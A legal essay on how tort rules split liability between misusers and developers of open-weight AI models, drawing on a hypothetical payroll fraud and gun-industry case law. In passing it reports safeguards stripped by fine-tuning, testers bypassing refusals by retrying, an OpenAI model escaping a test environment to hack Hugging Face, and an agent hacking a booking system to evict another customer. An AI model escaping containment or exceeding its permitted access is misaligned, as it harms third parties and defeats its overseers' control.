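# How splitting liability between misusers and developers shapes open-weight release decisions

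## Open-weight release, misuse and the legal terms

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. When someone uses such a model to harm a third person, a court must decide whether the developer owes the victim anything, and how much of the loss the developer bears if the wrongdoer is poor, abroad or unknown. The liability rule also affects the earlier decision to release the weights. A developer that expects to pay for harm caused by others may spend more on safeguards or keep the weights private.

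In a hypothetical case, a company trains a language model and posts its weights on a public website. A hobbyist downloads a copy, trains it further until it no longer refuses requests for help with hacking, and posts the altered copy under a new name. Months later, a criminal runs that copy on a rented server and uses it to break into the payroll system of a small haulage firm and empty the firm's account. The firm has never dealt with the developer or the hobbyist. Police trace the server to a false name and a stolen card, and get no further. Of the developer, the hobbyist and the criminal, only the developer has both a known address and a large bank balance.

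Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency says attackers' costs have fallen largely because hacking frameworks are easy to get and work with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (The resellers sell illicit access to models that stay on a provider's servers, so open weights are only one source of supply.) AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out actions, have also done damage that nobody ordered. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a test in July 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to get him into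 a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties have responded by pressing for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. A rule written for runaway agents may well also make developers liable when criminals misuse models they have downloaded, even though that is a different problem.

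### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what output it produces from a given input. The developer sets them by training the model on a very large number of examples, and the result is, in effect, a file. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes two ways to give people access to the model. The developer can keep the file private and offer access only through a web page or an API (a channel through which one program calls another). The provider of such a hosted model can watch how people use it and cut them off. Or the developer can release the file to the public, and then anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without asking permission.

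The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from wholly private models, through chat applications and remote customisation, to downloadable weights and finally to releases that include the training data and code. Most "open source" models are only open-weight, since their developers hold back the training code and data, and some come with a restrictive licence. For liability, the important step is the release of downloadable weights, because the file then leaves the developer's control. Licence terms that forbid fraud do not hinder people who intend to commit it.

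Any liability rule that discourages the open release of models gives up some of its benefits. Bengio and colleagues list among the beneficiaries researchers who could never afford to train such a model themselves, developers who adapt one to a neglected minority language, and users who keep sensitive data on their own machines. Three facts that shape the developer's legal position weigh against these benefits.

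Developers cannot recall an open-weight release. A website can take down the listing, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. NTIA cites a company that released its weights over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which to stop the copying. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. Nearly every precaution available to the developer therefore has to come before publication, and a mistake can keep leading to legal claims for as long as copies circulate.

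Anyone with the weights can also try to remove the safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. NTIA notes that customising a finished model takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than building one, and that whoever removes the safeguards can then share the result with everyone else. In the haulage case, the hobbyist did this, so the criminal needed only a search engine and did not have to know how to retrain a model.

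Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave two leading open-weight models a series of hacking tasks in 2026 and met little resistance. One model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. On the narrower tasks, both models performed about as well as the best closed models released four or five months earlier. They were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost roughly $85 on the closed models used for comparison, against an estimated $46 on one open-weight model and $1.19 on the other. People can get past a hosted model's refusals too, so the difference there is one of degree, but the provider can notice the trick, block it and close the account. Researchers are working on weights that resist tampering, with uncertain results so far.

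The developer also cannot see who uses the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a downloaded model may run on the user's own machine, on general-purpose cloud servers, or with a company that specialises in running models for customers. By default, the developer cannot observe its use in any of these places. Specialised hosts do know which models they are running, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers might arrange some monitoring with them. In the haulage case, the developer could not have spotted the fraud while it was under way and cannot tell the victim who committed it. If a court makes the developer pay, its right to recover the money from the criminal is worthless unless the criminal is identified.

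### The chain of parties

One company makes most of the important choices about a hosted model, while open release spreads those choices across several parties. In the essay *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026), the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, describes what each party controls and argues that each should answer for its own part. The table extends that idea to deliberate misuse.

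| Party | What it can control | What is out of its hands |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, testing, built-in safeguards, documentation, whether and when to publish | Copies already in circulation, later changes to them, who runs them |
| Modifier (anyone who changes the model before its use) | What further training adds or strips out, whether to pass the altered copy on | What later users do with that copy |
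| Hosting company that distributes the files | Checks on uploads, information about a model's origin, access restrictions, removal of listings | Copies held elsewhere |
| Hosting company that runs models or rents out computing power | Whom it accepts as a customer, what monitoring it does, when it cuts someone off | Models on private machines |
| Misuser (the person who deliberately uses the model to do harm) | The target, the tools, whether to commit the wrong at all | Very little |
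| Victim | Its own security and its checks on payments | Everything upstream |

"Hosting company" covers two different businesses here, and neither is the same as the provider of a hosted model. One party can also fill several rows. A capable criminal may modify the model alone, and a developer may publish the weights while selling access to a hosted version. Buytaert adds the product builder, who connects a model to data and tools and decides which actions need a human's approval. In criminal use, the product builder is usually also the misuser. The hacking frameworks in the NCSC's warning are software that security professionals wrote to test defences, and attackers have used them against other people's networks.

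Buytaert's principle works well for accidents, where each party is solvent and somebody plainly skipped a step. It helps the haulage firm less, because Buytaert would reasonably hold the user liable for deliberate misuse, and the user has vanished. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement on a US Senate website, also reasons from control but puts the weight on developers and some deployers, because they have the most control over whether a powerful system falls into the wrong hands and because liability does too little to deter people who already know they are breaking the law. Buytaert is mainly considering who has control at the time of the crime, while Arnold is considering who has it at release. Their views are closer on the most dangerous models, since Buytaert accepts that if a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release could be the last point at which anyone had meaningful control.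 The hobbyist is harder to place on either view, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should answer for a model that someone has modified for harmful purposes.

### The legal terms

The haulage firm would sue in tort, the law that lets people claim compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts. Tort law applies to a new technology even if no statute covers it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects it to be the main form of governance for advanced AI in the United States until legislators put stronger regulation in place.

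Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The firm would have to show that the developer did less than a reasonable developer would have done, for instance by publishing the model without testing how much it helped with break-ins. Under strict liability, a developer is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The firm would still have to connect its loss to the model, but the developer's testing would not be a defense. A careful developer therefore pays nothing under negligence but pays under strict liability for any harm its care failed to prevent.

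*Contributory liability* and *contributory negligence* are often confused. Contributory liability is liability for knowingly helping or inducing somebody else's wrong. A developer that coached a fraudster in removing the safeguards would be an obvious candidate. Contributory negligence is fault by the victim that contributes to the harm. If the haulage firm had left its payroll password on a public page, the developer could raise that as a defence, and the court might reduce the damages or, in the few places that keep the old strict rule, refuse them altogether. Defendants will have reason to try this defence, since Martin reports the NCSC as saying that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

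The remaining terms concern a victim with a good claim against more than one party. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz 1998), a survey of the economics of such cases, sets out the main alternatives. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the liable parties, but no more than that in total. Under several liability, which Kornhauser and Revesz call "non-joint", each party pays only its own percentage, and the victim bears whatever it cannot collect. Older statutes and judgments may use "several" differently. In the traditional common-law phrase, defendants who were "severally" liable each owed the full amount, almost the reverse of the modern sense. Open Casebook's *Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act (1955)* warns that usage varies between jurisdictions and is sometimes contradictory.

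Contribution is a claim that a party who has paid more than its share brings against the others who are liable. It is unrelated to contributory liability or contributory negligence. Where the law allows contribution, courts usually divide liability equally or according to each party's fault. A developer that had paid the haulage firm in full could seek contribution from the hobbyist and the criminal for their shares.

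A victim would probably get nothing from the criminal, who is judgment-proof, meaning too poor, too well hidden or too far away for a court order to produce any money. The hobbyist may also be judgment-proof, for lack of savings. The victim can't count on collecting from the developer either. Small laboratories publish weights as well as large companies, and they may not have enough money to pay. Chinese firms have become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a victim outside China may win its case and still struggle to collect.

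Kornhauser and Revesz show that under strict liability, it makes no difference whether liability is several or joint and several, as long as every defendant can pay. If the criminal cannot pay, the choice of rule determines who absorbs the criminal's share, which is likely to be the largest in a case of deliberate theft. Joint and several liability puts that share on the developer, if the developer is liable at all, while several liability leaves it with the victim, the haulage firm.

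## Deciding whether a developer is liable at all for a stranger's misuse

The haulage firm and the developer have a loss to divide only if the developer is liable in the first place. In an American negligence case, the firm would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached the duty, and that the breach was a factual cause of the loss. It would then have to meet the argument that the loss is the criminal's doing alone, because a deliberate crime came between the release and the theft. A judge can end the case at any of these points. (Claims for aiding and abetting, and the federal immunity for online services known as Section 230, raise separate questions.)

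No suit against an open-weight developer over a stranger's misuse of its weights had come to light by early December 2026. Two suits followed an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes model files. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported in September that a public interest law group had sued, arguing that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state sued in November, alleging that the company knowingly tested the technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Neither suit involves misuse by someone outside the company. *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, which Ramakrishnan cites, comes closer because the victim was a third party. The complaint alleges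 that a chatbot fed a user's delusions about his mother, whom he then killed. But OpenAI hosts that chatbot and could have monitored the conversation. Applying the tests below to downloaded weights therefore means predicting what a court would do.

### A duty to strangers

American judges often begin with the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, which courts are free to adopt or ignore. Under § 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Under § 19, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably gives someone else the chance to do wrong. For example, a hotel that hands room keys to anyone who asks may have to compensate a guest robbed by someone who got a key that way.

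Taken literally, § 19 would cover most sellers of useful things, since some of their customers will be criminals. The commentary therefore lets judges rule, as a matter of policy, that a whole category of defendants owes no duty. Ramakrishnan quotes its examples: courts have held that car dealers need not check that customers have valid driving licences, and judges should review claims against gun shops before any go to a jury. An open-weight developer would ask for a similar ruling, arguing that posting weights is now ordinary for a software company.

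The best precedent for holding a developer liable is probably *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation in possession of anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and use in a murder. As Ramakrishnan reads the cases, courts often refuse to excuse a defendant when a criminal gets hold of something dangerous in its possession and the harm is severe and highly foreseeable. An open-weight developer goes further than failing to guard its model, because it gives the model to everyone. Whether that counts against the developer depends on whether the model is more like anthrax or more like a car. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is closer to anthrax, but a general coding model that is also good at breaking into computer systems is much harder to classify.

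Some people in the industry oppose any liability for the underlying model. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications. Ramakrishnan calls the no-liability position indefensible but leaves open how far a developer's duty should extend.

The haulage firm also faces a problem that has little to do with AI, because Section 7 covers physical harm and the firm lost money. American negligence law recognises a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances, and Ramakrishnan notes that this could complicate a claim over funds stolen from a bank account. The firm's claim might therefore fail for lack of a duty, while that of a patient injured when the same criminal shut down a hospital's computers would not. If courts take that line, developers will not be liable for a great deal of ordinary cyber-fraud, however the law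 divides damages. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty to cover agents that do things the law forbids people to do, such as defrauding a customer. An agent that breaks into a payroll system on a criminal's orders arguably fits that description, though the proposal is mainly a response to models that misbehave unprompted.

The developer might also argue in its defence that it gave the model away. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026) describes a tacit assumption that the "open source" label brings automatic immunity. It traces this assumption to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from tort claims and that American courts have largely abandoned. Choi's *Tainted Source Code* (2025) compares free code with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's generosity did not change its liability, but legislatures later created safe harbours, which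 protect defendants from liability if they meet stated conditions. By that reasoning, open-weight developers who want protection should ask a legislature for it and expect the protection to be limited.

Choi is persuasive on immunity, but the food comparison gives less support to the rest of the haulage firm's case. Tainted food is already bad when the charity hands it over, and it harms the person who eats it, whereas here the recipient of the gift harmed somebody else. Drafting an immunity for "open" models would be awkward in any case. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification carried over into the AI debate from open-source software.

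The best reply to Choi is that a developer that publishes weights collects little of what they are worth to the researchers and small companies that use them. If it must pay for all the harm, it will publish less than would be good for everyone. Ramakrishnan makes this argument against strict liability and points to vaccines, where liability probably drove useful products off the market. But the argument supports a forgiving negligence rule, not immunity, and Choi asks only for due care. They still disagree about how much the benefit to strangers should count. Choi thinks it does not offset the usual reasons for requiring care, while Ramakrishnan would let a judge narrow the duty itself because of it.

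### Breach, including the decision to publish

If there is a duty, the firm must show that the developer breached it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that plaintiffs would have to prove negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry's norms are still forming. With open weights, the case will depend on what the developer did before release, and above all on whether it should have published the weights.

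Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, doubts that negligence law can deal with that last question. In Weil's view, courts will not hold a defendant liable for an activity it carried on carefully, even if the activity was too dangerous to undertake. Ramakrishnan disagrees, with good legal authority. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid, a British judge, reasoned similarly in 1951 that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. A court could likewise find that a developer should have kept a model on its own servers, or given the weights only to vetted researchers. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims without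 a jury, particularly claims that a company should not have made the product at all.

The benefits of publishing a model weigh against finding its developer negligent. A model that finds security flaws helps the people who repair them as well as those who exploit them. Ramakrishnan expects that once many models can support serious cyberattacks, publishing another may often do more good than harm. So even a developer that knew some criminals would use its model was not necessarily negligent.

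A plaintiff might be able to skip this argument if the model did something egregious, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer negligence from that behaviour alone. The proposal is sensible for malfunctions, but it would do little for the haulage firm, because the altered copy followed the criminal's instructions, as the hobbyist had trained it to do.

### Factual cause and the substitute model

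The haulage firm has to prove that the criminal used this developer's model. A hosted provider's logs may settle that, but an open-weight developer has none. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release, because victims will find it harder to trace attacks to their models. Negligence partly offsets this incentive, because a developer that chooses the riskier form of release without good reason is more likely to be found in breach of its duty of care. Strict liability removes that offset. The haulage firm has a better chance of proving the link than most victims, because the police found the rented server and a copy of the model may still be on it.

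In a negligence claim, the firm must prove that the developer's fault caused its loss, not just that the model was involved. If the fault was a failure to test the model for hacking ability, the firm has to show that testing would have changed the outcome, perhaps because the developer would have seen the results and kept the weights private. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims against AI developers and counts that as a reason for strict liability.

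Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when a defendant was plainly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about an excessive drug dose, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have found him, but the court awarded full damages.

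Even with that help, the hardest objection the firm faces in the case is that the criminal might have downloaded a different model and emptied the account anyway if the developer had never published its own.

A developer can realistically argue that the criminal would have used another model, since the two open-weight models in AISI's tests were close substitutes on the narrower hacking tasks. Under the ordinary test of factual cause, the plaintiff must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If a jury thinks it 70% likely that the criminal would have managed with another model, the hacked firm recovers nothing. If every victim is in the same position, the developer pays none of them, even though its release made the difference in roughly three cases out of ten. Arguing that the developer should have built better safeguards does not solve the firm's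 problem, because a criminal who found one model's safeguards hard to strip could also have switched to another model. Strict liability does not solve it either, because the firm must still prove cause.

When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, tort law makes an exception and holds the person behind each fire liable, since otherwise both would escape liability. But the other model played no part in the harm to the haulage firm, so it is more like a second fire that had not yet reached the house. To rule for the firm, a court would have to extend the exception. A decent argument for doing so is that if each of five careless developers can point to the other four, none of them ever pays, and the defence gets stronger as more developers are careless.

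The litigation over DES, a drug given to pregnant women that injured their daughters, offers some support for holding a developer liable even when the misuser could have turned to a rival's model. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let plaintiffs who could not identify the manufacturer recover from several of them according to market share, although any of those companies could have said that a rival would have supplied the drug anyway. The analogy is limited because the manufacturers sold essentially the same drug, while models differ in ability and in how easily people can strip their safeguards. Downloads are also a poor measure of market share, because one download can be copied thousands of times.

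Without a new rule, the result will depend on evidence about the alternatives. The firm should ask whether a stripped copy of another model was available at the time, whether it could have done this job, and what it would have cost to run. Cost may matter a good deal, because AISI's simulated attack cost nearly forty times as much on one open-weight model as on the other, and a criminal who attacks thousands of small firms might not do so at the higher price. A large group of victims can use such evidence more easily than one firm can, because a single firm has to show that it would have been among those spared.

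Whether the developer was careless depends on what it knew when it published, but causation depends on which substitutes were available when the crime took place. The first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability may have no substitute to cite at first. A few months later, when others have caught up, it can use the defence against new victims even if the original release was reckless.

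### The criminal's act as a superseding cause

Under an older view, a developer would often escape liability for a stranger's misuse. Many courts treated a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that frees anyone who was careless earlier from liability. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued companies that had made the fertiliser in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the companies could not have foreseen the bombing and that the bombers' crime was the supervening, or superseding, cause of the injuries.

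The older view had an exception even before the Third Restatement. Under § 449 of the Second Restatement (1965), a criminal act does not free a defendant from liability if the likelihood of such an act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Someone whose job is to keep burglars out can't escape liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar. Section 19 of the Third Restatement follows the same reasoning. If the haulage firm has persuaded a court that publishing the model was careless because criminals would use it for break-ins, the developer can hardly argue that it isn't responsible for a break-in.

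So the question is again foreseeability, and AI developers are in a weaker position on it than the fertiliser companies were. Ramakrishnan notes that leading companies have publicly pledged to test their models for misuse. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A developer that publishes such results has documented the danger in advance, which helps plaintiffs. This gives companies a reason not to test, which Ramakrishnan considers a serious flaw in relying on tort law.

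The developer has a stronger argument against liability when pointing to the hobbyist than when pointing to the criminal. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which a developer trains its model not to defame people and someone else removes the safeguard and reposts the result. Ramakrishnan thinks it much less clear that the victim should recover in that case, and warns that allowing such claims might make open-source development unaffordable. But people have been removing safeguards from open models for years, so developers can easily foresee it. A court that held the developer liable anyway would in effect be ruling that safeguards anyone can remove are not reasonable care for that model. That standard is plausible for a model with catastrophic abilities, but severe for one whose most likely misuse is fraud.

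### Product liability

The firm could instead claim that the model was a defective product. Depending on the state and the type of defect, this may spare it from proving negligence, but it must first show that weights are a product. American courts have not settled whether software is one. A federal trial court in Florida held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot was a product, and a Missouri appeals court held the same of a ride-hailing app. A California state court had gone the other way on social media platforms in 2023, while letting negligence claims proceed. All of these defendants ran a service. A file of numbers that a stranger downloads for nothing is a further step. (A separate EU directive on defective software applies from December 2026.)

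The developer must also have sold or distributed the model commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release arguably qualifies if the developer is seeking a business advantage, such as more demand for something else it sells. A release with no commercial motive almost certainly does not qualify. A university laboratory and a large company could therefore publish equally dangerous weights and face different liability rules. Courts could drop the commercial requirement, but then hobbyists who pass models on in good faith would count as distributors too. Negligence has no commercial requirement, which is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for preferring it.

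The defect must also have been present when the product left the developer. The developer's published version refused to help with hacking, but the hobbyist's version did not. This leads to a dispute that is not purely verbal. The developer will say that the hobbyist added the defect, while the firm will say that it was there all along, because the refusals were so easy to remove.

The firm's version generally requires a safer design the developer could have used, and according to Ramakrishnan, tamper-resistant weights do not yet provide one. Courts rarely find a product defective when it has no safer alternative, unless it also has very little social value.

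Some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. That test suits injured users but works badly for bystanders. In the fertiliser case, the product claim failed because the plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. In the haulage case, the consumer is the criminal, and the model was no less safe than the criminal expected.

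Other scholars would treat an AI system like an employee, whose employer pays for wrongs committed on the job. Courts would have to invent a new version of this rule to apply it to open weights because, as Ramakrishnan argues, a model no longer acts on the developer's behalf once other people have it.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

The last route is strict liability for activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The standard example is blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into computers and that guardrails will always be imperfect, so some risk remains after every reasonable precaution. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciphering new research to decide what reasonable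 care is.

Porcaro admits that the claim might fail, since courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm and not to stolen money or data. The claim also fits open weights less well than hosted models, because Porcaro would make the hosting provider and the user jointly and severally liable. In the haulage case, the developer is neither the user, who has disappeared, nor the host, a company that rented out a server, perhaps without knowing what ran on it.

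Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Precedent supports that forecast. Ramakrishnan finds that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. In gun cases, for example, judges have reasoned that the danger lies in improper use, not in the sale. The Third Restatement also excludes activities in common usage, so the claim against each developer weakens as more developers publish dangerous models.

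A legislature could override all of this, but it would have to decide which abilities to cover. Strict liability for every misuse would go much too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and doubts that any court would make the developer pay merely for releasing it. A narrower statute might cover only abnormally dangerous abilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably qualify. But the drafters would also have to decide whether to cover a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds them only in simple code. Ramakrishnan objects that the only sensible way to draw the line is to ask how much risk each ability adds and what justifies releasing it, which is what a court would ask in a negligence case.

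## What the cases against gunmakers show

American courts have spent decades deciding whether gunmakers must pay for crimes committed by people they never dealt with, and these cases have produced more law on the question than cases against any other industry. Plaintiffs have usually lost, for several different reasons, some of which depend on how companies sell guns.

### Negligent marketing in New York

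A friend shot Stephen Fox and left him permanently disabled. Nobody found the gun. The friend could not remember getting it, but he had apparently bought it from someone selling out of a car trunk, who said it came from the South. Fox joined a federal suit that relatives of people killed with handguns had brought against the industry in 1995. The plaintiffs argued that the makers marketed their guns carelessly, oversupplying states with weak gun laws while knowing that the surplus would reach criminals in New York. They wanted the makers to supply only dealers with proper shops, train sales staff to spot straw purchasers (people who buy a gun for someone else) and limit multiple purchases.

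Only one of the guns had been found, so the trial judge let the plaintiffs rely on market-share liability, as in the DES litigation. The jury held three makers responsible for Fox's injuries and put the losses of Fox and his mother at $4 million. Each maker owed only a percentage of the damages equal to its share of the national handgun market (0.23%, 6.03% and 6.80%), for a total of $522,000. Even if the verdict had stood, Fox and his mother would have collected about 13% of their loss.

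The plaintiffs lost their verdict against the gunmakers on appeal. The federal appeals court asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the makers owed a duty of care and whether market share was a proper way to divide liability. In *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001), the state court answered no to both questions.

The court held that foreseeing a harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. New York law rarely makes anyone responsible for controlling strangers, partly because liability could then be limitless. Any victim of gun violence might sue. A typical crime gun had also passed through a distributor, a retailer and often several later owners or a thief before reaching the shooter. The plaintiffs had not shown that better marketing would have closed off the source of Fox's gun. Their proposed reforms would also have stopped many lawful sales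 by responsible dealers, and they had no statistical evidence that the types of dealer they wanted to exclude supplied more crime guns than others.

The court left open a narrower claim. Under negligent entrustment, a supplier can be liable for the harm that results from giving a dangerous object to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. A gunmaker might therefore have a duty to stop selling to a distributor that it knows, or has reason to know, regularly supplies traffickers. Federal data for 1998 linked 1.2% of dealers to over 57% of the crime guns traced to current dealers. The court noted that high sales or thefts might explain the pattern, but accepted that proof of a core of corrupt dealers could change its view of duty. It refused to make gunmakers find those dealers themselves, because the federal firearms agency did not tell makers why it was tracing a gun or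 what it found, and because private investigations could endanger undercover officers. In *Williams v. Beemiller*, a later suit by a shooting victim against a gun's maker, distributor and resellers, a lower New York appeals court distinguished *Hamilton*, according to the New York Appellate Digest.

The court rejected market-share liability because guns, unlike DES pills, are not interchangeable and the makers had not all behaved alike. A company with 6% of the market had not necessarily created 6% of the risk. The court also refused to relax the rule just because evidence was missing.

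One of the court's footnotes bears on the problem of substitute models. The trial judge had put the extra risk from careless marketing at 33% but awarded damages as if it were 100%. The Court of Appeals remarked that, even if the gunmakers had owed a duty and market-share liability had applied, the plaintiffs could apparently have recovered only in proportion to the added risk. If a hacker had a 70% chance of managing with another model, the hacked firm would recover 30% of its loss under that approach and nothing under the ordinary test of causation. But the remark was not part of the holding and was meant to limit damages, so a plaintiff who relied on it to obtain them would be asking a court to extend it considerably.

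### The federal shield and its exceptions

Cities and other plaintiffs brought many similar suits in the 1990s, and Congress responded in 2005 by passing the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA). The Act (official text on govinfo) bars civil actions against makers and sellers of guns for damages or other relief "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of their products. Some exceptions let a victim sue a supplier convicted of transferring a gun for use in a crime, or a seller for negligent entrustment or negligence per se (breaking a safety law, which courts treat as carelessness). Another exception covers defective products, but it is little use to a crime victim because the Act treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole legal cause of the injury.

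Most of the litigation concerns the predicate exception, which allows a suit if a gun company knowingly broke a state or federal law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of its products and that violation was a proximate, or legally sufficient, cause of the harm. The exception only lifts the federal bar. The victim still needs a valid claim under some other law, according to *Predicate Exception*, Everytown Law's guide for plaintiffs.

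Courts have disagreed about which statutes qualify. New York City sued gunmakers in 2000 under the state's general criminal nuisance law, and a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw the case out in 2008. It held that a statute qualifies only if it expressly regulates firearms, has been applied to gun sales, or clearly implicates those sales, and that the nuisance law met none of these tests.

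Much of the argument in the later gun cases is about getting past the immunity PLCAA gives gunmakers. Congress has passed no similar law for AI developers, so the victim of a misused model would not face that immunity.

### Advertising and the Sandy Hook settlement

In December 2012, Adam Lanza killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle. Remington's group of companies had allegedly made the rifle and sold it through a distributor to a shop, which sold it to Lanza's mother in 2010. Families of nine victims sued all three businesses. They argued that selling such a rifle to civilians at all was negligent entrustment and an unfair trade practice, and that Remington had marketed it wrongfully.

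The Connecticut Supreme Court, in *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International, LLC* (2019), rejected most of this. Selling a rifle that was legal at the time did not make the companies responsible for crimes committed with it. But the families could try to prove that the companies had knowingly promoted the rifle for "offensive, military style combat missions" against perceived enemies. Such use would be illegal, and Connecticut's unfair trade practices law forbids advertising that encourages violent crime. The court found no clear sign that Congress had meant to take that power away from the states. The vote was 4 to 3, as the law firm Day Pitney's *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019) notes. The majority accepted a general consumer law as a predicate statute, which is hard to reconcile with the Second Circuit's 2008 approach.

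The families settled for $73 million in February 2022, months before jury selection, so no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced Lanza. They also gained the right to publish thousands of pages of Remington's internal documents. Remington had filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and NHPR's *Families of Sandy Hook victims reach $73 million settlement with Remington* (2022) reports that its four insurers paid the full amount of coverage available. The size of the settlement is therefore weak evidence of what a court would have awarded. The settlement does show that a victim can collect from a failed company if it bought enough insurance, which is relevant to claims against small AI laboratories.

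### What counts as aiding an unlawful sale

Mexico has a single gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, yet it says 70% to 90% of the guns police recover at crime scenes came illegally from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American gunmakers and a wholesaler. It relied on the predicate exception, arguing that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers who sold to the cartels' straw purchasers.

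A federal appeals court let Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers proceed. According to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, whose author had signed a brief supporting Mexico, the judges imagined a maker, a distributor and a dealer together at the border, passing guns to ten customers, eight of them known cartel agents. The maker then refills the order and changes its advertising to please the cartel. The court thought this was fairly close to what Mexico alleged.

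The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Howe explains in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* that aiding and abetting requires both an act that helps the crime and an intention that it succeed. Justice Elena Kagan had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the makers knew it. But Mexico had not identified particular dealers or crimes. It complained mainly that the makers treated rogue dealers like everyone else, which the Court considered indifference rather than assistance. The Court drew on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 ruling on online platforms, to determine how much assistance such a broad accusation requires.

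A better-documented claim might survive. According to Just Security, the decision requires plaintiffs to show how a maker dealt with specific reckless or criminal dealers, who are normally two steps down the supply chain. The Court did not decide whether the makers' conduct was a proximate cause of Mexico's losses. Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that the exception might apply only after a separate proceeding has found the company guilty of or liable for the underlying violation.

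### State laws written to fit the exception

New York's legislature had already tried another way to get around PLCAA. A 2021 statute prohibits gun companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct. It also requires them to adopt "reasonable controls and procedures" against the unlawful possession, sale and use of their products. State and local officials can sue, as can people who have been harmed. In effect, the legislature created the duty that the court in *Hamilton* had refused to impose, and did so in a statute that expressly regulates gun sales.

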